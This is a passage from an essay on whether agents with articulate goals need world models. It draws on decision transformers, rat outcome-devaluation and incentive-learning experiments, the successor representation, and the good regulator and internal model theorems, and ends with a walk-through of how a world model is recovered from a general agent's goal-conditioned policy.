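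A commenter on Ngo's more recent post *On Goal-Models* describes a working system of this kind, the decision transformer. Its designers train a network to predict what comes next in recordings of agents, such as Atari players. They then specify a desired result, such as the player eventually winning, and the system takes the action that the network predicts would come next in a recording with that result. The system works decently even though it has no reward function at this stage and the network can't necessarily estimate how likely the goal is.

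Such a system also has the kind of weaknesses that the central argument would predict. The commenter notes that it has no notion of causality and doesn't reliably pick the action most likely to lead to the requested result. For example, a robot might be trained on recordings of a porter who enters corridor A only after checking by phone that it is clear. The recordings leave out the phone calls, and in them entering A always goes with a quick delivery. When asked for a quick delivery, the robot will enter A whether or not there is a cabinet in it, because it has learned which actions accompany quick deliveries rather than what its own actions would cause.

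Another reply is that a good enough policy of this kind contains a model even if no one built one in. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of goals, an algorithm can recover approximate predictions of the environment from the agent's policy. These predictions become more accurate as the agent's success rate rises and as it can handle longer goals. The guarantee is trivial for goals with only one stage.

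This reply is a strong defence of premise 3 but a weaker defence of premise 2. Even if an outsider can extract predictions from a policy, the agent may not be able to use them to compare one goal with another. Much depends on how many goals the policy covers. If each of ten features of the building can be wanted, unwanted or irrelevant, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible goals, including "deliver the water and spare the vase". A policy trained on only a handful of these can switch between them, but it may have no way to adjust for the vase's value. If a policy handled nearly all 59,049 goals after training on a few, it would be stubborn to insist that it lacked the relevant links just because no component is labelled "model".

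### Goals that shape the model

In the central argument, the agent has a model first and picks out a goal within it. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Nadav Amir, Stas Tiomkin and Angela Langdon argue that the model also depends on the goal, because the goal determines which states the agent distinguishes at all. Someone crossing a busy road needs to represent the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi needs to represent which cars are taxis and whether they are free. Amir and colleagues take inspiration from the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that we group different objects as "cups" because they serve the same purpose, such as drinking, and not because of a similarity that was already there.

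They define an experience as a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal as a preference ordering over probability distributions of experiences. Distributions that the goal ranks as equally good form a single "telic state", from the Greek *telos*, meaning "end". If you only want to walk to the park, six routes there all belong to one telic state. If you also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass a café belong to a different telic state from the rest. Learning means changing the agent's policy until the experiences it produces come close to a desirable telic state.

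If goals create the states, it looks odd to say that goals require a model made of states. But the theory itself still needs prediction. The probability of an experience is a product over its steps:

P(experience) = ∏ P(action | history) × P(observation | history, action)

The first factor is the agent's policy, and the second is a model of its environment, which the paper assumes is fixed without addressing how the agent acquires it. So goals determine which differences between outcomes matter, but information about which acts lead to which outcomes has to come from something else. This mutual dependence is compatible with the conclusion that articulate goals need a model.

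To revise a goal in light of its consequences, an agent needs some information that its current goal doesn't require. For a robot that cares only about delivery, corridors A and B lead to the same telic state (if we ignore the discount), so the robot can ignore the vase. Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024), in *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, call this deliberate ignorance and regard it as crucial for agents with limited resources, because finer distinctions can require more complicated policies. But a robot whose representation left out the vase would have nothing to attach a penalty to when its owners later set one at 0.5.

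Goals can also affect predictions in a less useful way. *separating prediction from goal seeking*, a forum post mostly about human psychology, describes people who refuse to imagine futures without the thing they are clinging to and are then unprepared for failures they could have foreseen. An agent saves effort by leaving an irrelevant vase out of its model, but leaving out the cabinet because it blocks the way to the water defeats the purpose of having a model.

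Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (February 2026) goes further and treats a goal as a kind of model that represents how an agent wants the world to be, instead of how it thinks the world is. He contrasts this with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible state of the world but usually depends only on simple features, such as how much people consume. An architect with a great cathedral in mind has a rich sense of how its parts should fit together, but might have no idea what number to give a slightly worse cathedral or a 60 per cent chance of this one. Ngo calls the idea "fairly inchoate" because he doesn't claim to know what a world model is either.

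If Ngo is right, every goal of this sort would already be a model, which threatens to make the conclusion of the central argument trivial. But an architect could have a model of the finished cathedral without having a model of what happens when the masons remove the scaffolding, and the goal would then be represented but not yet articulate. Ngo's proposal improves on the prediction robot in another way. The robot's goal was a rule with one number in it, about as shallow as a goal can be, and the rule didn't include why the water mattered or what could replace it.

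Ngo also suggests that the need to choose between predicted futures depends on how far the agent is from its goal. A rocket locked on to a target can steer by feedback, without evaluating every possible miss. A high-school student who wants to run a major company can't rely on feedback in this way and has to choose a plan by how likely it is to succeed. This seems a fair limit on premise 2. Near its goal, even an agent with an excellent model may do best to rely on feedback. Its goal is then articulate only because it could go back to predicting if something changed.

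### A model without a goal

Even if an agent needs a world model to have an articulate goal, having one is clearly not enough. A commenter on *faq what the heck is goal agnosticism* proposes a system that searches through a tree of possible actions but leaves the evaluation function blank for the user to fill in. Until the user does, the system can work out where actions lead but has no basis for preferring any of them. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* makes a similar point about networks trained to predict, which can produce a convincing continuation of a goal-seeker's behaviour without seeking that goal themselves. A model may also represent the world in detail but include neither itself nor the effects of its outputs. Ngo's 2020 example is an advanced physics or language model.

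Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas treat this separation as a design principle. They divide agency into goals, the capacity to act, awareness of the situation and the capacity to plan. Someone who wants tea has all four, but they can also come from different systems. Google Maps plans a route, but the driver chooses the destination. A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goals, which are the patient's. In such cases the goal may be articulate only for the combined system, since neither the driver nor the map alone links the destination to the roads. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas warn that it may be difficult to build a powerful general planner without it also becoming somewhat goal-directed.

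Some philosophers would make having a model essential to agency. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) says that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model counterfactual outcomes of its actions, and the forum post *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?* says that goal-driven behaviour by definition requires an internalised goal, a world model and a way to search with it. These definitions settle too quickly whether a model is necessary, because anyone who attributes goals to a Q-learner will reject them. But the post's list is at least a reminder that the model is only one of several components.

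In *Representation and Agency*, Shea adds that an agent with several goals has to trade them off in a fairly stable way, or it will undo with one action what it achieved with another. Shea holds back at a buffet because his friends would think less of him if he gorged himself, and this works only if he doesn't reverse his priorities a minute later. Better prediction doesn't make the trade-offs stable. If the robot's penalty for breaking the vase swung between 0.5 and 0 from one trip to the next, it would take the long corridor on Monday to spare the vase and break it on Tuesday, even with a perfect world model.

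## How do experiments separate aiming at an outcome from habit?

A hungry rat presses a lever and a sugar pellet drops out. The rat may be pressing in order to get the pellet, which psychologists call goal-directed behaviour, or the sight of the lever may merely trigger a response that was rewarded in the past, which is a habit. The two look the same from outside, so experimenters change how much the rat wants the pellet, or what the lever does, and see whether the rat adjusts its pressing before it can learn to do so by trial and error.

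### Belief and desire in a lever press

People usually explain an action by a belief and a desire. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Butterfill's lecture notes *Instrumental Action*, someone pours because she wants Zak's glass to be full and believes that pouring will fill it. In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed that an animal's action should be explained this way only if it meets two criteria. The action must depend on a belief that it causes the outcome, so a rat should press a lever less once pressing no longer affects the supply of pellets. It must also depend on a desire for the outcome, so the rat should press less once it no longer wants pellets.

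Together the criteria come close to what an articulate goal requires, but neither covers side effects.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that no single experiment can refute a claim about what an animal believes. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won’t Go Away*, agree that a rat may fail a test because the experimenter changed the wrong thing. But they would rather risk some wrong verdicts than have no test, since people are tempted to explain even a sunflower's turning towards the light by what it wants. This seems reasonable, as long as a single failed test isn't treated as proof.

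### Learning a maze for nothing

The oldest relevant experiment predates these criteria by sixty years. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats through a maze of 14 T-shaped units once a day. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and a third found none until day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* shows from the original data that on day 12 the third group did as well as the rats that had always found food.

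The rats had evidently learned the layout without any reward, which psychologists call latent learning. A simple Q-learner would have done much worse. After ten days without reward, all its stored values would have been zero, and credit from the first meal would have spread back through the maze by about one junction per run.

Even the rats that never ate in the maze made somewhat fewer errors as the days went by, which weakens the evidence because it suggests the runs may have carried some reward, perhaps just being lifted out at the end. But a reward that small seems unlikely to explain such a large improvement overnight.

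### Making the food worthless

Outcome devaluation tests the desire criterion directly. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the first demonstration with illness, by Christopher Adams and Dickinson in 1981. Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then, several times, they let some of the rats eat pellets and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. Control rats received the pellets and the injections at separate times. When all the rats could press the lever again, those that associated the pellets with illness pressed less than the controls.

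The lever delivered nothing in this last stage, which psychologists call an extinction test. If it had still produced pellets, a rat could have pressed it, tasted something disgusting and gradually given up, as a model-free learner would. Since pressing produced nothing for both groups, a rat that pressed less because of the illness must have combined two things it had learned separately: that the lever produces pellets, and that pellets are now bad.

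The effect depends on the amount of training. Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 did not, even though they would no longer eat the pellets.

Dickinson argued in 1985 that an action becomes a habit when the animal stops experiencing how its rate of responding affects its rate of reward, rather than after a certain number of repetitions. A practised rat presses at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences what happens to its food supply when it presses less. Some reward schedules have the same effect with little training. If food becomes available only every so often, pressing twice as fast hardly increases the supply, and rats on such schedules form habits sooner than rats for which every press has the same chance of producing food.

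Later results also suggest that the number of times a rat has pressed a lever is a poor guide to whether pressing has become a habit. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats that had worked for alcohol for at least 100 sessions still pressed less after free access to alcohol had reduced their desire for it. By contrast, *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports that 13 rats responded to devaluation after one session but became insensitive to it within six. There, the lever slid into the cage at the start of every trial, giving the rats a conspicuous cue to react to.

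An animal acting from habit may still know what outcome its action produces. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* models habit as a way to save time, because working out consequences is slow and stops being worth the delay once the animal's stored values are reliable. In 2003 Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross found direct evidence that the knowledge survives. When they temporarily inactivated a small region of the prefrontal cortex in overtrained rats, the rats became sensitive to devaluation again. A failed devaluation test is therefore good evidence about what controls the behaviour at that moment, but much weaker evidence about what the animal could predict.

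### When the act makes no difference

To test the belief criterion, experimenters leave the food alone and change what the act does. Suppose that in any second in which a thirsty rat presses, water arrives with probability 0.05, and that otherwise no water comes. The contingency is the difference that pressing makes:

ΔP = P(water | press) − P(water | no press) = 0.05 − 0 = 0.05

The experimenter now also delivers free water with probability 0.05 in each second without a press. A press is still as likely to produce water as before, but ΔP is zero. This change is called contingency degradation, and rats respond by pressing less. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* reports that rodents, primates and some birds are extremely sensitive to such changes.

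Free water could also reduce pressing by quenching the rat's thirst or keeping it busy at the spout. To rule out these explanations, experimenters train a rat on two actions that earn different foods and then give it one of the foods for free. The rat cuts back mainly on the action that earns the free food, although the distraction is the same for both actions.

An omission schedule is a harsher test, because the act now prevents the outcome. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of a pigeon that pecks a small light because it has learned that the light signals food. The experimenter then withholds the food on any trial in which the pigeon pecks. After enough trials without food, the light no longer attracts the pigeon, and it stops pecking. The food then returns, the light signals food again, and the pigeon resumes pecking. Their pigeon went through two full cycles in 40 trials, and they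 say the cycle often continues indefinitely.

Allen and Bekoff had suggested that such animals might hold a reasonable but mistaken belief. Chicks that approached a food bowl under an omission rule still reached it about 30 per cent of the time, which might be enough to persuade them that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson answer that a belief that pecking produces food can't explain when pigeons resume pecking, because they do so after holding back and being fed, and it is getting food without pecking that makes them start again.

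Steven Byrnes thinks psychologists conclude too much from cases like this. His *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes an experiment in which rats got food at the end of a corridor only if they took long enough to arrive. The rats ran too fast at least half the time. Byrnes thinks they were plainly imagining food at the end of the corridor and running to get it, and that if the technical definition of instrumental behaviour excludes this, the definition is at fault. He may well be right about what the rats expected. But the belief criterion concerns what the animal knows about its own act, and a rat can know where the food is without knowing that it will lose the food by hurrying.

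### Tasting the food again

In these designs, the experimenters assume they know when the animal's desire has changed, which turned out to be the hardest part. In experiments that Bernard Balleine published in 1992, rats that had learned to press for food while hungry pressed just as much after a large meal, unless they had already eaten that food while full. Similarly, rats that had learned to press for a new food while full did not press more when they became hungry, unless they had already eaten that food while hungry.

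In Balleine and Dickinson's theory of incentive learning, a rat assigns a value to each food in each state of need, and it learns that value by eating the food in that state. On this theory, hunger affects the rat's pursuit of food through the learned value, not directly.

Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, found the same pattern with thirst. Their rats first drank a flavoured solution, half of them after 22.5 hours without water and half when water was freely available. All of them then learned to press a lever for the solution while they were not thirsty. Next, the experimenters made half of each group thirsty and tested all the rats with a lever that delivered nothing (seven rats per condition). Thirst increased pressing only in the rats that had drunk the solution while thirsty. When the lever delivered the solution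 again, thirsty rats from both groups pressed at similarly high rates, so those that had first drunk it while thirsty didn't simply like it more.

A further experiment checked that the rats had learned about a particular drink instead of becoming generally excited by the cage. Each rat drank one solution while thirsty and a different one while not, and then learned to press a separate lever for each. When the rats were thirsty again, they favoured the lever for the solution they had drunk while thirsty before.

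Balleine and Dickinson found that when rats fell ill once after drinking sucrose, they kept pressing the lever as much as before until they had tasted the sucrose again and found it unpleasant. In the 1981 experiment, pellets and illness were paired repeatedly, so the rats had already had the chance to taste the pellets again after falling ill.

Then Robert Rescorla reported that rats pressed the lever less after one bout of illness, even without tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the distance between the action and the food explained the conflicting results. They had 16 thirsty rats perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. They injected half the rats with lithium chloride immediately afterwards and the other half six hours later, too late to create an aversion. In a second experiment, they injected all the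 rats immediately and let half of them taste the sucrose again before the test.

| Action | After the illness alone | After another taste of the sucrose |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the chain | No detectable change | Falls |
| Last before the sucrose | Falls | No further change |

A rat that has not tasted the sucrose again therefore sets out for it as readily as ever and loses interest when it is nearly there. Butterfill's *Preference vs Aversion* retells an anecdote in which Dickinson noticed the same thing in himself on holiday. Dickinson ate watermelon for the first time and later became ill from drinking red wine. Thirsty the next morning, he walked back to the melon stall. His appetite faded only when he saw the slices, and when he managed a bite he found he could no longer stand the taste.

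Some needs don't seem to require incentive learning. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that whenever a lever appeared, a squirt of disgustingly salty water in the mouth followed. Then they gave the rats drugs that produce a severe craving for salt. The rats had never needed salt before, but they immediately rushed to the lever and gnawed it.

Byrnes explains the difference by proposing two ways a need can lead to action. Innate circuits in the brainstem and hypothalamus can make salt attractive to an animal that lacks it, but they respond only to a strong expectation that salt is about to arrive, which fades quickly with delay and distraction. A more distant plan has to rely on a learned prediction of how good things will be, which reflects what was good before. The rat's brain contains the information that sugar water satisfies thirst and that the lever leads to sugar water, but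 in different systems that do not combine the two. The explanation fits the chain experiment well. Byrnes admits that the salt rats might instead have generalised from mild salt cravings and slightly salty feed earlier in life.

Generalisation certainly matters in other cases. Another laboratory failed to find incentive learning in rats that worked for weaker sugar water. Dickinson and Balleine repeated the experiment with a weak solution and got the same result. They suggested that weak sugar water tastes like plain water to a rat, and every laboratory rat knows what water is like when it is thirsty.

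So a rat can accurately expect what its act will produce and still misjudge what the product is worth to it. It foresees the pellet but doesn't work out how the pellet will taste on a full stomach. Instead it relies on a stored value, much as the value robot did, but its value is attached to the food rather than to a corridor. A rat that tastes the food once in its new state can therefore apply the correction to every act that leads to the food.

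An animal's knowledge of its goal's value therefore depends partly on past experience. The rat cannot tell what it wants from its bodily state alone. *On the origin of the reward function* makes the related point, in reinforcement learning terms, that food may be an innate reward, but learning plays a key part in how an animal comes to know the states in which food is desirable. An animal can also feel a change in value without using it to guide later actions. In *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making*, mice with reduced activity in the orbital frontal cortex still reacted to the changed value of sucrose as they drank it, but did not use the experience to adjust their later pressing.

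Incentive learning also complicates the overtraining results. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports that tasting food while full had less effect on rats that had been trained on the lever for longer. However, the effect returned when the experimenters gave heavily trained rats more of the food while they were full. Some animals that seem to act from habit may still be pursuing an outcome whose value they have not updated.

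*A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reviews evidence that humans can immediately value a neutral, unfamiliar outcome if it fits their current goal. For example, someone told that blue tokens now count as points will work for them without first learning what it is like to own one. Rats can't do this and have to experience an outcome to learn its value. Dickinson's walk to the melon stall suggests that people still have this older mechanism too.

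### Habits that people won't form

According to Balleine and O'Doherty's *Human and Rodent Homologies in Action Control* (2009), people and rodents rely on similar brain circuits for goal-directed control and for habitual control. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009) had people practise pressing buttons for snacks, then eat their fill of one snack. They reported that people who had practised for one day pressed less for that snack, while people who had practised over three days kept pressing.

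That result has been very hard to repeat. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues published five failed attempts to produce habits by overtraining. Two used versions of a task in which people avoid something unpleasant, one used a task in which people must withhold responses for outcomes that have lost their value, and two independently repeated Tricomi's experiment. More practice didn't make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of the five. Four laboratories then made a joint attempt, with a plan registered in advance, and in 2022 Eva Pool and colleagues reported no overall effect of training.

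People do form habits, but an ordinary devaluation test can miss them because it gives people time to override them. Robert Hardwick and colleagues offered this explanation in 2019. They had people practise matching symbols to keys for days, then swapped some of the keys. Participants pressed the new keys when they had time to think, but often pressed the old ones when they had to answer within a fraction of a second. This agrees with the finding that rats' goal-directed behaviour came back when part of their cortex was switched off.

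### Two steps and a rare transition

Many studies of people use the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, instead of devaluation. A participant first chooses between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A leads to a green screen 70 per cent of the time and a blue screen 30 per cent of the time, and choosing B reverses these probabilities. On each screen the participant chooses again and may win money, and the chance of winning changes slowly over the experiment.

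The informative trials are those on which A leads to blue, the rare result, and the participant wins. A simple model-free learner repeats whatever preceded a win, so it chooses A again. A planner reasons that blue has become more attractive and that B is the better way to reach it. Say the participant now expects to win 70 per cent of the time on blue and 40 per cent on green:

Value of A = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49

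Value of B = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.61

The 17 participants used both model-free learning and planning. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as expected from model-free learning, but this effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as expected from planning. Activity in the striatum, a region that tracks errors in predicting reward, also reflected values computed in both ways.

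For several years researchers interpreted this as two systems working side by side. In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare showed that the mixture may come largely from participants misunderstanding the task. With fuller instructions, people's choices were mainly model-based, with little if any model-free influence. They also showed that a pure planner with a wrong model of the task can look like a mixture of the two. Thomas Akam and colleagues found in 2015 that some learners that do no planning can also look like planners on the task, if they learn which first choice is most likely to be rewarded after each pattern of recent rewards.

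The two-step task is therefore a less direct test of goals than devaluation. A participant's score depends on what they think the rules are, and experimenters don't check whether the participant still wants the money.

### Storing where a policy leads

An agent can also store something between a bare action value and a full world model. In 1993 Peter Dayan proposed the successor representation, which records how often the agent can expect to visit each state in future if it keeps to its present policy. Visits further off count for less:

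M(s, s′) = expected discounted number of visits to s′, starting from s

To get the value of a state, the agent multiplies these expected visits by the reward it now associates with each place:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

The agent can learn M by the same kind of error correction that a Q-learner uses, but with visits in place of rewards. It stores rewards in a separate list, so it can change either M or the rewards without relearning the other.

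In 2017 Ida Momennejad and colleagues ran an experiment that shows what this arrangement can and can't do. Participants learned two fixed sequences of states, 1 → 3 → 5 and 2 → 4 → 6. Suppose state 5 gives a reward of 10, state 6 a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. From state 1, the discounted expected visits are 1 for state 1, 0.9 for state 3 and 0.81 for state 5, so state 1 is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. By the same calculation, state 2 is worth 0.81.

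The participants then had further experience that began at states 3 and 4, so they never saw the opening states again. For some, the two rewards had swapped places. For others, the routes had swapped, so that 3 now led to 6 and 4 led to 5. Either change makes state 2 the better place to start. Three kinds of learner would value the opening states as follows:

| What the learner stores | After the rewards swap | After the routes swap |
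|---|---|---|
| Values only | State 1: 8.1, state 2: 0.81 | State 1: 8.1, state 2: 0.81 |
| Successor representation and rewards | State 1: 0.81, state 2: 8.1 | State 1: 8.1, state 2: 0.81 |
| Each step and rewards | State 1: 0.81, state 2: 8.1 | State 1: 0.81, state 2: 8.1 |

The successor learner handles the new rewards by updating its reward list. When the routes change, it learns that state 3 now leads to state 6, but its entry for state 1 still contains 0.81 visits to state 5. It kept only that total, without recording that the route to state 5 goes through state 3, so it can't correct the entry until it starts from state 1 again.

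People changed their preference more after the rewards swapped than after the routes did, but they adjusted somewhat to the new routes. A pure successor learner would not have adjusted to the new routes at all, and a full planner would have adjusted equally well to both changes. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine a successor representation with some step-by-step prediction.

A second experiment makes it less likely that new routes are just harder to learn than new rewards. Every route stayed the same, but a change in reward meant that participants should make a different choice at the middle step. They found this harder than an ordinary change in reward, as they had with new routes. A successor representation predicts this difficulty because it records where the old choices led.

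### Does anticipation come in degrees?

Dayan's successor representation weakens the classic experiments as evidence for a step-by-step world model. A successor learner would pass an outcome devaluation test, since it only has to change its reward list. It could also show latent learning, because a rat wandering through an unrewarded maze would still learn which places it tends to reach. An experimenter has to change the route to show that an animal predicts individual steps.

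Anticipation seems to come in degrees, but agents can't all be ranked on a single scale by how close they are to a full planner. The rat in Balleine's experiments expects the right food but misjudges its value, whereas an agent that learns a successor representation can revise the value at once but be wrong about how to reach the outcome. The overtrained rats complicate this further, because an animal may have a prediction and not use it.

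Premise 2 of the central argument, which requires an agent with articulate goals to link acts to outcomes in advance, should therefore specify whether that link includes the steps between act and outcome. An agent can drop a goal that has lost its value, or choose a different one that its present habits already reach, without knowing those steps. But it needs to know them to find another way when someone blocks its usual one.

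## Does success at many goals prove that an agent has a model?

The experiments on rats tested for anticipation directly, but several mathematical results seem to let us infer from an agent's success that it contains a model of its surroundings. If they are right, any sufficiently successful agent has the links between acts and outcomes that the central argument requires. But the definition of "model" varies greatly between these results, and in the oldest ones it is very weak.

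### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that nobody can control a complex system well without making a model of it. In their account, the system produces an event from a set S, the regulator responds with an event from a set R, and the two events determine an outcome from a set Z. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, for example, S includes the bird's flight, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z includes hits and misses.

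For the proof, they count regulation as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measure this by the entropy of the outcomes, where p(z) is the probability of outcome z:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied.

Suppose a greenhouse has cold, mild and hot mornings, and a regulator that can heat, cool or do nothing. If it heats on cold mornings, cools on hot ones and otherwise does nothing, the greenhouse always reaches 20 degrees and the entropy is zero. The theorem says that the simplest of the best regulators responds to each event in S in only one way. If a regulator sometimes cooled and sometimes heated on hot mornings, with different results, shifting probability from one response to the other could make the outcome more predictable, so the regulator would not be one of the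 best. All of a best regulator's responses to a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without doing worse.

In the theorem, "model" means only the rule that remains, from events to responses. "If cold, heat; if hot, cool" is such a rule, but it is a policy that contains no information about what heating does. The rule can even ignore the events. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator. Its angle is a constant function of the hole's position, but it would be odd to say that the putter models that position.

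The theorem has other gaps. A regulator that always heats a greenhouse to 45 degrees also achieves zero entropy, so it counts as "good" even if the heat kills all the plants. Conant and Ashby also admit that some equally successful regulators are not models, although they call these unnecessarily complex. An example would be a regulator that tosses a coin to choose between two identical heaters.

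They nevertheless concluded that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment. The conclusion has been very influential. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, a forum post from 2024, reports that their paper has over 1,700 citations. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), wrote that the paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. His criticism is fair if readers take "making a model" in its usual sense.

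### The internal model principle

Control engineers developed a more demanding result in the 1970s, the internal model principle. Suppose, for example, that a ship's stabilising fins must cancel a perfectly regular swell, and their controller senses only the tilt of the deck. Once the fins cancel the swell completely, the deck is level and the sensor reads zero. But the fins still have to move in time with the waves, so the controller must generate the rhythm itself.

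The engineer W. M. Wonham gave a general version, which covers a source of disturbances (the swell), the thing to be controlled (the ship) and a controller. As Thobani sets it out, it makes four assumptions:

1. The state of the disturbance determines the states of the ship and the controller.
2. While regulation is perfect, the sequence of the controller's states is enough to work out how the disturbance began.
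3. The whole system eventually reaches a good state and stays in one.
4. In a good state, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.

It follows that each state of the disturbance corresponds to a different state of the controller, and that the controller moves through its states by its own rule. A controller that mirrors the disturbance in this way has an "internal model".

This is a stronger notion than Conant and Ashby's, because a controller that never changes can't mirror a swell. But its assumptions exclude much ordinary control. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that a controller often can't ignore its surroundings even when it is on target. A thermostat that keeps a draughty room within a degree of its target has to keep reacting to the draughts. In their own restatement of the principle,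 to show that the controller models the disturbance itself and not just the whole system of which it is a part, they must also assume that each state of the disturbance goes with exactly one state of everything else, which they find hard to justify.

More importantly for this question, they point out that the "model" in the principle is a mapping that an outside observer draws between two systems. It needn't be a mechanism inside the controller.

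### A bicycle's suspension and a rock on a beach

Thobani objects that such mappings are too easy to find. In his first counterexample, a bicycle with a suspension spring rides over bumps that get smaller until the ground is level. The ground is the disturbance, the frame is what is to be controlled, and the spring is the controller. The spring's length corresponds one to one with the height of the ground under the wheel. The spring settles once the ground is level, and with suitable definitions all four assumptions hold.

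But the spring matches the ground because the ground is pushing on it, not because it predicts the ground, and the match would disappear if someone lifted the wheel. One might require a controller to keep mirroring the disturbance even when the disturbance isn't pushing on it, as the fin controller does. Thobani's second counterexample also meets this requirement. Waves reach a beach at regular intervals, alternately high and low. A high first wave throws a rock far up the beach, while a low one drags it down to the seabed. Later waves don't move the rock. The rock also emits radiation in a reliable pattern, so it contains a kind of clock that is never in the same state twice.

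The rock's location records how the waves began, and its clock records how much time has passed. Together they determine the height of the present wave. We can group the rock's states into those that coincide with a high wave and those that coincide with a low one. The rock moves between the two groups exactly as the waves alternate, so it has an "internal model" of them.

The match between the rock and the waves comes entirely from how the rock's states are grouped, and one can only group them by looking at the waves. Thobani argues that nobody could use the rock to predict a wave without an infinitely long list of which state belongs to which group, unless the states in each group also had something else in common. Li and colleagues had a similar reason for allowing only simple translations between a network's activity and the world. If the rock carried a watch, the translation would be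 simple, since odd ticks would go with one kind of wave and even ticks with the other. An angler could then predict the waves from the watch, but the angler, not the rock, would be using it as a model.

Thobani suggests, as a first step, that a system has a genuine model only if an agent uses some of the system's variables as predictions about the world and can exploit those predictions to succeed at a task. This is close to what premise 2 of the central argument requires. But neither of the older theorems proves anything about use, so neither supports that premise.

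Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, by contrast, accept that anything that regulates successfully has a model in some sense. In their account, an observer first decides which combined states of agent and environment count as good. The agent regulates successfully if there is a set of good states that the system never leaves once inside. The observer then interprets each state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that set. For example, an observer might interpret "heater on" as the belief that the room is below 20 degrees. According to the theorem, these beliefs always change consistently with what the agent does and senses, as a careful reasoner's would, except that the agent may forget things.

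Virgo and colleagues' theorem applies to every good regulator, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief an observer attributes to it is always that the door is somewhere in the range where it stays open. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one, by contrast, has beliefs that change with the evidence. Virgo and colleagues call the doorstop's model trivial, and they stress that the beliefs and goals belong to the observer's description as much as to the agent. The theorem is sound, but it can't show that an agent anticipates anything, because it applies equally to a doorstop.

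### Many goals instead of one

*General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses an agent's success at a great many jobs to recover a world model in the full sense, an estimate of P(s′ | s, a). This is a much stronger conclusion than we could draw from something that does one job, such as a doorstop.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can always see which state it is in, the probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. The last condition excludes any building in which a broken vase stays broken, because the robot can't get back to a state in which the vase is intact.

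There is no reward. The simplest goals are to be in one of a set of states, or to take a certain action in one of those states, either now, at the next time step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these simple goals, and the number of simple goals in the sequence is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal with alternatives is the depth of its longest sequence.

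The agent is a policy that takes a goal as an input. For each goal up to depth n, it must succeed with probability at least (1 − δ) times the best any policy could achieve, where δ is the failure rate. If the best possible policy would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. The theorem does not depend on how the agent works or how it was trained.

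To recover a probability, an outsider gives the agent goals that amount to bets. Suppose a swing door opens on 30 per cent of pushes, and the outsider wants to learn this from the robot's choices. The robot must push the door ten times, coming back to it after each attempt. It has two ways to succeed:

- turn left first, and then have the door open at most k times
- turn right first, and then have the door open more than k times

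The first turn has no effect on the door, but it commits the robot to one side of the bet. The outsider doesn't even need to watch the pushes, because the first action already shows which side the robot has chosen. The outsider then asks again with a larger k:

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Right |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
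| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

The best policy switches at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 3/10, or 0.3. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 would have to switch at the same point, because choosing the worse side at k = 2 or k = 3 would make it fail too often. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the outsider's estimate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result recovers the whole world model.

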